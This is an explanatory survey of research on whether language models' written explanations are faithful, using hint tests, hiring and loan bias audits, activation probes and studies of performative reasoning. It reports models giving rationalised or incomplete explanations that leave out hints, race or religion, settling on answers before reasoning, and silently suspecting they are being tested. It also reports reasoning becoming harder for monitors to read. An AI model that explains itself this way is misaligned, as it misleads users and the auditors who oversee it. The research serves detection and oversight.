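GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek R1's rate was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04% (two pairs) with a limit of 1,024 tokens of extended thinking, and slightly higher with a limit of 64,000. On some questions it had previously declined to answer, Claude reasoned for longer and ended up inventing a justification for "yes" or "no".

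These figures are much smaller than the 75% of hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention, but they have a different denominator. The hint test counts only answers that the hint changed, whereas the 4,834 pairs were counted whether or not the model's leaning affected its answers. The 0.04% therefore mostly measures how rarely the leaning had a large effect, not how openly the model would report the leaning when it did.

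Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions may instead arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. In some pairs, models gave different release dates for the same film. If a model recalls a different date each time, each explanation could accurately report what it believed when it answered. This account is less convincing for the Ajay River case, where the model placed both locations correctly each time and changed only what it counted as "south".

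The same study found models using plainly illogical steps to reach correct answers to hard maths problems, without disclosing that they had skipped the proof. When shown one of these steps in a separate conversation, the same model classified it as illogical. This comes close to testing an explanation against the model's own beliefs, although a model might overlook a flaw while writing a proof and notice it only when asked to check.

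### Names and affiliations that change decisions

Omissions have more serious consequences in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés with names changed to suggest different races or genders. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in simple settings this nearly eliminated bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models consistently favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

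Both a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10% to 11% more often. The decision changed with the name on 63 résumés, but the model's reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, but even if half of them did, about 30 explanations omitted a decisive factor. The instructions against discrimination may have contributed to the omission, since citing race would have shown that the model had disobeyed them.

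Removing names doesn't solve the problem. Models also favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal many things besides race, but the preference shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the models' internal representation of race. This suggests that race was at least part of what the models inferred from the college.

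Karvonen and Marks chose which traits to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice for hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. It then writes two versions of each application, one emphasising the attribute and one removing it, and the model being tested makes a decision on both. A statistical test checks whether the decisions that differ mostly favour the same version. The search drops any attribute the tested model cites in more than 30% of its responses to those pairs.

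The search found the effects of gender and race that Karvonen and Marks had reported, along with some that nobody had proposed. QwQ-32B, for instance, favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Google's Gemma 3 models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Most of the effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points. To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases either secretly or openly. The search detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

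A model could cite the deciding factor every time and still fall below the 30% threshold, because some decisions may change by chance. In the opening loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. An effect of 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 pairs means about 93 more decisions changed in favour of minority religions than against them. The reported significance level implies about 350 changed decisions in total, so roughly 220 favoured minority religions and 130 went against them. If the 130 were due to chance, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, and religion decided only the remaining 90 or so. A model that cited religion whenever it was decisive would then cite it in only about a quarter of the changed decisions. The 12.4% figure still suggests that Claude left religion out of many explanations where it mattered, but not that it did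 so in nearly 88% of them.

A model can also mention an attribute and still mislead. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often mentioned an applicant's background only to describe it as irrelevant. The search counts this as a mention, so it could miss cases where race affects a model's decisions but the model writes that race is irrelevant.

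### How size and length affect the score

In the largest comparison of models, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters on three common-sense tasks. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. In one question, a person was entering a building while an older man swept the ground. Qwen2.5 72B was 99.8% confident that the text didn't settle whether the man was outdoors. When the researchers made the building "greyish", the model became 93.8% confident that the man was outdoors, and its explanation didn't mention the word.

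The simplest score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question, so Siegel and colleagues also measure the correlation between whether a word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. The table shows how the two scores can differ, using invented figures for 1,000 inserted words, of which 20 change the answer.

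| Explanations | Mention words that changed the answer | Mention words that didn't | Simple score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 50% | 0.27 |
| Long | 18 of 20 | 392 of 980 | 90% | 0.14 |
| Repeat the whole question | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 100% | Undefined |

The long explanations mention nearly every influential word, but also hundreds of irrelevant ones. This greatly lowers the correlation because so few words change the answer. Whether short or long explanations count as more faithful therefore depends on which score is used and how often the inserted words change the answer.

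To get around this, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of several lengths. They plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned, and the score is the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the explanations don't distinguish the two kinds of word, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The short and long explanations in the table would together score about 0.83.

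On every measure, faithfulness rose with task accuracy and with model size within each family. Kalyvas and colleagues found the same trend in models' edits to their own inputs. Young found almost no relationship between size and how often models acknowledged hints, but compared models from nine families, whose developers train them differently. The two OLMo models, from the research institute AI2, fit the pattern Siegel and colleagues found, with rates of 56.9% at 7 billion parameters and 81.0% at 32 billion.

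Siegel and colleagues warn against extending their result to cases where a faithful explanation would reveal something objectionable, because the common-sense tasks they used create little conflict between plausibility and faithfulness. The conflict is greater for a hiring model that favours certain names, since a faithful explanation would have to mention that bias.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

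Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. Any readable account of a model's computation has to leave most of it out, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete even though the steps it states helped produce the answer.

In the hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations for changed answers didn't acknowledge the hint. When each of those chains of thought was replaced with an ellipsis and the model answered again, its answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% with larger models. In those cases, the written reasoning had affected the answer.

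A second experiment separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees the original question and the reasoning it wrote without the hint. Adding the hint to the question while keeping that reasoning might raise the probability to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Keeping the original question but using the reasoning written with the hint might raise it to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. With hints from a professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint. When metadata stated the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the reasoning was closer to a rationalisation.

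Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question and measured the chance that at least one would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, with the professor's opinion as the hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 samples. They take this as a sign that the single explanations were incomplete. But if each explanation has a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is about 90% (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A user who reads one explanation would usually learn nothing about the hint.

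The researchers reply that random variation should produce similar growth for every type of hint, but extra samples barely helped the small models with metadata or visual cues. Different starting rates could also explain this, since a 0.1% chance that one explanation mentions the hint becomes only a 1.6% chance that at least one of 16 does. The experiment also doesn't show that longer explanations would have mentioned the hint, because the researchers drew more explanations instead of asking for longer ones.

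The judge that decided whether an explanation acknowledged a hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the explanations it marked as acknowledging a hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real acknowledgements. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis test using only explanations without any words from the hint, and their findings held.

Their evidence refutes the claim that a chain of thought that omits a hint has no effect on the answer. It does less to address the worry that omissions mislead people. Turpin's post divides the reason for an answer into the written explanation and whatever led the model to write it, and a reader sees only the first. In the loan case, the postcode might lead the model to write at length about debt, and that reasoning might then lead it to refuse the loan. The reasoning would affect the decision, but an applicant with the same debt and a different postcode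 would get the loan.

The hint results therefore measure how often models report a known influence, but not how much of their reasoning is false. The same is true of the hiring results, where the omission is what an auditor most needs to know about. Calling explanations incomplete is a poor defence when they contradict each other. In the pair of loan applications that differed only in religion, mentioning religion would have made both of Claude's explanations more complete, but their claims about the debt-to-income ratio would still have conflicted.

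## Reading the model's beliefs about its input from its activations

The tests so far rely mostly on what a model writes. If a hint or a postcode influenced an answer without appearing in the explanation, it should still have left some trace in the model's activations. A researcher with access to those activations can use a probe to look for that trace.

### How to build a probe

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, building on the results of earlier layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each one. A predictor can learn which patterns in these numbers go with a particular fact, even though a person can't read anything from them directly.

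Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the loan model has registered that an applicant's debt is high. The work has four steps:

1. Run the model on 2,000 applications, and save the numbers it computes at one layer for the last token before its decision.
2. Label each application according to whether the debt is high.
3. Train a predictor on 1,500 of the labelled lists.
4. Test the predictor on the other 500.

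The predictor is often a logistic regression, like the one Freedman and Toni fitted to models' choices:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

Here p is the estimated probability that the debt is high, and each a is one of the activations. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the language model. Researchers often prefer a simple formula like this because a more powerful predictor might compute the answer from details that the language model never combined, so its success would reveal less about the language model.

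The researcher should test the probe on applicants who don't appear in its training data. If the probe is trained on one version of an application and tested on a copy with a different postcode, it can succeed by recognising the applicant. The researcher will probably try several layers, and should choose between them without using the test cases, because picking the layer with the best test score would exaggerate how well the probe works.

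The usual measure of a probe's performance is its *AUC* (area under the curve), which Siegel and colleagues also used to score explanations. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose a probe for high debt gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three applicants with high debt, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two with low debt. There are six ways to pair an applicant with high debt with one with low debt, and the applicant with high debt scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the cases, so it can be high even if nobody has found a sensible cut-off for the scores.

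### Detecting the influence of an unmentioned hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) applied probes to the hint test in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They used three open models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) and four multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint, then with a hint pointing to each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, or an answer inserted into the conversation as though the model had already given it.

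They sorted the responses by comparing the answers with and without the hint. The table shows an example of each label when the hint points to B.

| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Aligned | B | B |
| Resistant | A | A |

"Motivated" refers to motivated reasoning, in which someone argues for a conclusion they have already chosen, but the label is based only on whether the answer moved to the hinted option. Resistant cases are easy to recognise from the final answer, but motivated and aligned cases are much harder to tell apart because both end with the hinted answer and the reasoning may look the same.

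To focus on unacknowledged hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed every response whose chain of thought contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't apply this filter to the inserted answers, so only the results for the other two types of hint are strictly about explanations that never mention the hint.

They first tested whether a probe could recover which option the hint had pointed to. At the end of the chain of thought, the probe was right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma on every benchmark and hint type, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. Accuracy for Llama was lower, but still well above chance.

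Recovery also changed over the course of the reasoning. For Qwen on general knowledge questions with an expert's hint, accuracy at one middle layer was 0.99 at the start, fell close to chance midway through, and returned to 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint was still in the prompt, where later computations could draw on it, so the fall in accuracy doesn't mean the model had lost the information.

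They then trained probes to separate motivated from aligned cases and compared them with a *chain-of-thought monitor*, a second model that reads the written reasoning. The monitor, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, received the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint, and scored how likely the hint was to have changed the answer. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as the monitor, which read all of it.

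In one case, Qwen answered A to a science question, then switched to B when the metadata listed B as correct. In its reasoning, it argued for B without mentioning the metadata. The monitor judged that the metadata hadn't changed the answer, while the probe scored the case 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

A practical detector that runs before the model starts reasoning must also tell motivated cases from resistant ones, because there is no final answer yet to show which cases are resistant. The probes had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82 on this harder task. If the scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of non-motivated cases would catch about 23% of motivated cases at an AUC of 0.65 and about half at 0.82. That might be enough to select responses for closer inspection, but not to conclude that the rest are not motivated.

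The probes had an advantage over the monitor in this comparison because each was trained on thousands of labelled examples with the same model, benchmark and type of hint, while the monitor had only instructions. A stronger monitor, or one given examples, might have found more evidence in the same text. The activations therefore held evidence that GPT-5-nano missed, but some of it may also have been in the written reasoning.

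### Hidden facts in strategic games

Probes can also reveal what a model has inferred beyond what its prompt states. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this with three games in which each player has to infer something hidden. In one, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. The other two were a version of poker and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to blend in.

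They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each model chose its action. They also asked the models directly for the same hidden facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five:

- the opponent's strategy in the repeated game
- the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone
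- an opponent's card in poker
- the identity of the chameleon

The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon. For that, Sobotka and colleagues compared the model's activations with its internal representation of each candidate word, which is a cruder method than training a probe.

A probe might succeed only because the prompt contains the answer in an accessible form. The study checked this by training the same type of linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past actions. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is roughly the share of times the opponent chose each action, but it stayed near chance on the equilibrium. Since a linear predictor can't calculate the equilibrium from the payoffs, the model must have done at least some of the calculation before the probe read the result.

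It is less clear that the probe recovered what the model *believed*. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate that a linear probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it. They trained the probes on the true answers, so training rewarded them for finding the truth rather than what the model took to be true. The two are usually close, but they can differ in the cases that matter most for explanations. Suppose the loan model misreads a debt of £4,000 as £40,000. The original figure could still be present in the activations, and a probe trained on true debts might extract that figure instead of the misread one. If the model then gave the high debt as its reason, we would wrongly conclude that it didn't believe the reason it gave.

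A researcher can check whether a probe reports the model's beliefs, rather than what the input actually says, by testing it on cases where other evidence shows that the model is mistaken. If the model repeatedly states the wrong figure when asked to copy it out, the probe should report the same wrong figure. If the probe reports the true figure instead, it is a poor guide to what the model believes.

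### Information that is present but unused

In the hint experiment, the probes could recover the hinted option even when the model ignored the hint. Finding the postcode in the loan model's activations would therefore be weak evidence that the model used it, since the model has to process the whole application before it can disregard any part of it.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found a similar separation in arithmetic. They gave models multi-step problems and, in some, replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, such as 49 instead of 48. In all five model set-ups, including one with extended reasoning, a linear probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUC above 0.98. The result held on entirely new problems and on a type of error that wasn't in the probe's training data.

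But among the corrupted problems, the probe's score barely predicted which would end in a wrong answer, possibly because it was high for nearly all of them, whether or not the model recovered. Some other internal signal might still predict failure, but the result shows that a model can register an error in its context without correcting it. The models' stated confidence didn't predict failure either, because it took only two values, and their error rates were indistinguishable.

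Goel and colleagues also tried intervening when the probe flagged a possible error. Telling the model to recheck its work made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones. Generating several versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest error score worked better on Llama 3.1 8B, where it fixed four answers and made none wrong.

Sobotka and colleagues used *steering* to test whether a model used the information its probe had detected. They added the probe's weights to the activations to push the model towards a different belief about its opponent, then checked whether its choices moved towards those it made when that belief was true. In the repeated games, this happened in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was close to chance.

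The models also failed to use information they had. In about 95% of the repeated games, playing the best response to the opponent strategy decoded by the probe would have earned more than the model's own play. One cause was a bias towards whichever action was labelled "A". If such a model explained a move by citing its opponent's habits, its claim about the opponent might match the belief decoded by the probe, even though the model had chosen the move because of its label.

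Weak effects from steering are hard to interpret. The model may make little use of the information, or it may use a richer representation that the probe only partly captures, as Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge. A strong effect is better evidence that the model uses the information. For example, Karvonen and Marks weakened hiring models' preference for certain colleges by neutralising the models' representation of race. To show that a belief decided one applicant's outcome, a researcher would have to make the change while the model processed that application and see whether its decision reversed.

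### Labels that come from behaviour

Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled a case as motivated when the answer changed. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict whether the answer would change, and it may do this without detecting the hint's influence.

For example, suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly without a hint, and is equally likely to follow right and wrong hints. Its final answer will be correct 80% of the time in aligned cases but only about 7% of the time in motivated cases, because most hints that differ from its original answer point to a wrong option. A probe that detected only whether the final answer was wrong would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.87.

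Such a probe could still be useful for flagging doubtful answers, but it wouldn't show that the model internally represented the hint as its reason, which is what we want to compare with the explanation. One control is to compare motivated and aligned cases only where the final answer is wrong, so that detecting wrong answers no longer helps the probe. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and say they don't know which features their probes rely on.

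Another control is to predict the same labels without the activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write conclusions from logical premises, then trained probes to predict which conclusions would be correct. On new material, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted this better than any probe did before the model had written anything. A probe that appears to detect whether a model knows the answer may therefore be detecting how hard the question is.

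Careless labels can create a spurious signal. Villuri and colleagues first labeled conclusions as correct based on keyword overlap. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted those labels with an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the probe. When two language models judged the conclusions more carefully, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the visible features then beat the probe by even more, 0.947 to 0.818. The tested models often failed by writing fragments, so the failure was visible in the text.

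Where possible, it is safer to label cases by something the researcher controls, as Goel and colleagues did by corrupting the arithmetic themselves. For the loan model, the researcher would label an application by its postcode or level of debt rather than by whether the model refused it.

### Surface cues and badly placed thresholds

Even with correct labels, a probe may not read the intended belief. In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues showed Qwen3 0.6B a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, even for types of argument that were missing from the probe's training data.

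Much of the probe's success came from the conclusion alone, which weakens the evidence that the model has much more information than its answers reveal. Some invalid conclusions might sound odd, and a probe could reject those without any information about the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises, and separately by replacing them with premises from another problem. The AUC fell only to 0.82 without the premises and 0.83 with the wrong ones.

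The remainder did depend on the premises. Some of the invalid conclusions swapped the roles of two things, such as by changing "the lawyer paid the banker" to "the banker paid the lawyer". Both versions are equally plausible on their own, and the probe's AUC for these swaps was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. For negated sentences, however, the probe reached 0.93 without the premises.

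They removed the problem entirely with a task about an ant moving across a grid. The model had to judge whether the ant would finish at a given position, and each false position was the true endpoint of another route. The position alone therefore gave no clue to whether it was false, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.5. With the full question, the AUC was 0.70 for routes of two or three moves and 0.58 for longer ones that the model could barely follow.

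We could run a similar check on a probe for whether the loan model considers a debt unaffordable. If the probe does almost as well after we replace the applicant's income with someone else's, it is probably responding to the size of the debt rather than to the model's judgement of whether this applicant can repay it.

Villuri and colleagues also checked how much of the "hidden" knowledge was visible in the model's output probabilities. Before answering, a model gives each possible next token a score. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, without any probe. The model still always answered "yes" because this difference was positive for every conclusion. Subtracting a single constant from the difference raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

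With larger models, the probe's advantage over this simple measure almost vanished. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was 0.989 and the simple measure's was 0.980. A probe may therefore beat a model's stated answers only because the model's threshold is badly set. This could also explain some of the gap between probes and statements in the strategic games. Before describing a belief as hidden, researchers should compare the probe with the model's output probabilities, which are available even to auditors who can't see its activations.

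### Questions that create the belief they ask about

A researcher without access to a model's activations might ask the model afterwards what it had believed. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the researcher can then mistake a new answer for a report of an earlier state, an error he calls *deferred commitment*.

The argument uses a guessing game in which a researcher tells a model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", then later asks which it chose. When the model writes "DONE", its state depends only on the text so far, which is identical in every run. If the model then answers "7" in one run and "3" in another, the difference must have arisen when it answered the question, after it was supposed to have chosen.

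Shkolnikov tried this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and the answers were spread across the ten options. If the models had made the same secret choice in every run, the answers should have clustered around it. When he asked repeatedly during one game, the reported choice changed. Other researchers had taken such changes as a sign of drifting beliefs.

As a control, he put a choice into the prompt beforehand: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to that option, and the drift almost disappeared, so they could retain and report a secret choice when there was one. When the prompt also supplied a reason for the choice, the models later gave that reason, but they produced a reason even when the choice had come from random sampling.

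The argument applies most strongly to questions about motives. Asking the loan model why it refused an applicant may prompt it to construct a reason that didn't exist when it made the decision. A neutral question about whether the debt is high is less risky, because the application limits what the model can reasonably answer. But the answer shows what the model concludes when asked, and it may not have considered the debt when deciding.

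Probes have an advantage here because a researcher can save the activations from before the decision, and later questions can't change them. Shkolnikov's control is still worth copying. The researcher would put a known belief in the prompt and check that the probe finds it, and that the probe doesn't find it when it is absent.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only the property its labels define, so researchers won't find a postcode in the activations unless they think to train a probe for postcodes. Some newer methods avoid this limitation by producing a readable description of whatever the activations contain.

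*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train two copies of a language model together without labels. One copy turns a list of activations into a description in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations.

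These descriptions can include facts that a user never stated, such as their gender or occupation. When the Anthropic researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't write this down. They corroborated the findings with other methods. In the loan case, a description that mentioned the applicant's likely race would give an auditor a good reason to test whether race had affected the decision.

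The description is also written by a language model, so it needs checking too. Training does not directly reward it for being true or easy to understand. The two copies could in theory learn wording that helps with reconstruction but misleads a human reader, much as an explanation can encode an answer without justifying it. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, so even recurring themes need independent confirmation.

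The *Jacobian lens*, also from Anthropic, instead identifies individual concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. It averages over many positions in text to estimate how activations at each layer affect later ones, but some positions add a lot of noise. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* a version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor results. This version more reliably found the intermediate facts a model used in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

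These tools are becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

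## Comparing the written reasoning with the answer the model already holds

The loan model can also have a belief about its own decision. It may settle on a refusal before it writes anything, then spend several paragraphs weighing the applicant's debt against their steady job. This would be *performative reasoning*, in which the model writes as if the answer were still open when it is already confident of it. To detect this, a researcher has to find out when the model settles on an answer and when its text reveals that answer.

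### Interrupting the model

The simplest way to find out what a model would answer halfway through its reasoning is to stop it there and ask. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), testing a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, asked for an answer at each point, and checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after its full reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

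How much the answers depended on the written reasoning had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet algebra was the only benchmark where the answers depended on the reasoning more.

Lanham and colleagues called reasoning "post-hoc" if the model had settled on its answer before writing the reasoning, even though it stated the answer afterward. They didn't test whether a reader could tell this from the text.

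### Three readings at each point

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, made that comparison for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two benchmarks with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in a chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

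- An *attention probe* used the activations for all the text so far.
- A *forced answer* ended the reasoning early, supplied the opening of a reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D.
- A chain-of-thought monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the model was heading for, or replied that it couldn't tell. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself, and not to treat discussion of an option as a preference for it.

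The probe, the forced answer and the monitor were all meant to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. If the probe and the forced answer both point to B but the monitor can't yet predict the answer, the model's text has not yet revealed the answer the model would give.

The probes described earlier read the activations for a single token. When Boppana and colleagues trained a linear probe of this kind to work at any point in R1's reasoning, it predicted the final answer on MMLU-Redux only 31.85% of the time, little better than guessing. The attention probe was right 87.98% of the time. Many tokens in a long chain of thought have no bearing on the answer, and the model doesn't seem to store the answer at each of them. The attention probe learns to give more weight to the informative tokens and predicts the answer from their combined activations.

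A probe that reads the whole text so far might work out the answer itself instead of finding one the model already has. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels and found that it did no better than chance. But no method can predict random labels for new questions, so that probe would have failed even if probes can work out answers themselves. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from the model. On MMLU-Redux, R1's forced answers were also accurate from the start of the reasoning.

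### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues measure performative reasoning by how quickly the probe and the monitor improve as the text gets longer:

performativity rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They fit a smooth curve to each accuracy, take its slope at intervals of 5% of the reasoning, and average the differences between the slopes. The table uses invented figures in which accuracy rises in a straight line and the whole chain of thought has length 1.

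| Questions | Probe accuracy, start to end | Monitor accuracy, start to end | Slopes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% to 100% | 20% to 100% | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Hard | 30% to 90% | 25% to 90% | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hard, with less revealing text | 60% to 90% | 30% to 60% | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0 |

On the easy questions, the probe has little room to improve, so most of the text only lets the monitor catch up. On the hard questions, the two improve together, which suggests that the model is working out the answer as it writes. The last row shows a weakness of the measure. The rate is zero because the gap never changes, even though the probe is always 30 points ahead of the monitor.

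These are the rates for the real models, with the probe and then the forced answer compared with the monitor:

| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is largely performative on easy questions and genuine on hard ones. That describes R1 well, but for GPT-OSS, the rate on the harder benchmark was still about half its rate on the easier one, so a good deal of its reasoning there may have been performative too. Some of the early gap may also arise because the monitor was instructed to withhold a prediction when in doubt, while the probe always had to give one.

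The same analysis of smaller models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, suggests that larger models settle on an answer sooner. Averaged over the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, the best probe's accuracy rose from 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% for the one with 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. In the smallest model, probes could barely read the answer at first but did much better in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in smaller models, especially early on. Small models may have to work out answers that R1 can recall from memory. But most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed to find the answer, possibly because the probes' training was unstable, so these comparisons are less reliable than those for R1.

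### When the text changes direction

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If they did this while confident of the answer, the written doubt would not reflect what they believed. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark three kinds of turn in R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux: reconsiderations, sudden realisations and corrections of earlier steps. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses had 0.020 turns per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS also had fewer turns in its confident responses, with 0.053 per step compared with 0.096.

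The paper takes this as evidence that the turns express real uncertainty. Its summary says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is too strong. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that about 15% of its turns came from the consistently confident responses. In those cases, the text expressed doubt about an answer even though the probe showed little.

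Turns also weren't consistently linked in time to changes in the probe's confidence. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in confidence as in other ten-step stretches. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results for GPT-OSS were mixed. Changing the number of steps or the definition of a large shift altered the results substantially.

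On a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was over 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

The other question asked what `print tuple[0]` would output in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after R1 had considered each option. At step 38, R1 began discussing the differences between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. The reasoning corrected the answer, but a researcher who checked just before step 38 would have thought R1 had settled on B.

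### How settled is a settled answer?

If a model already has its answer, a developer can save computation by ending its reasoning early. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and used the probe's prediction as the answer.

| Benchmark | Confidence threshold | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 95% | 68% | 97% |
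| GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 50% | 97% |

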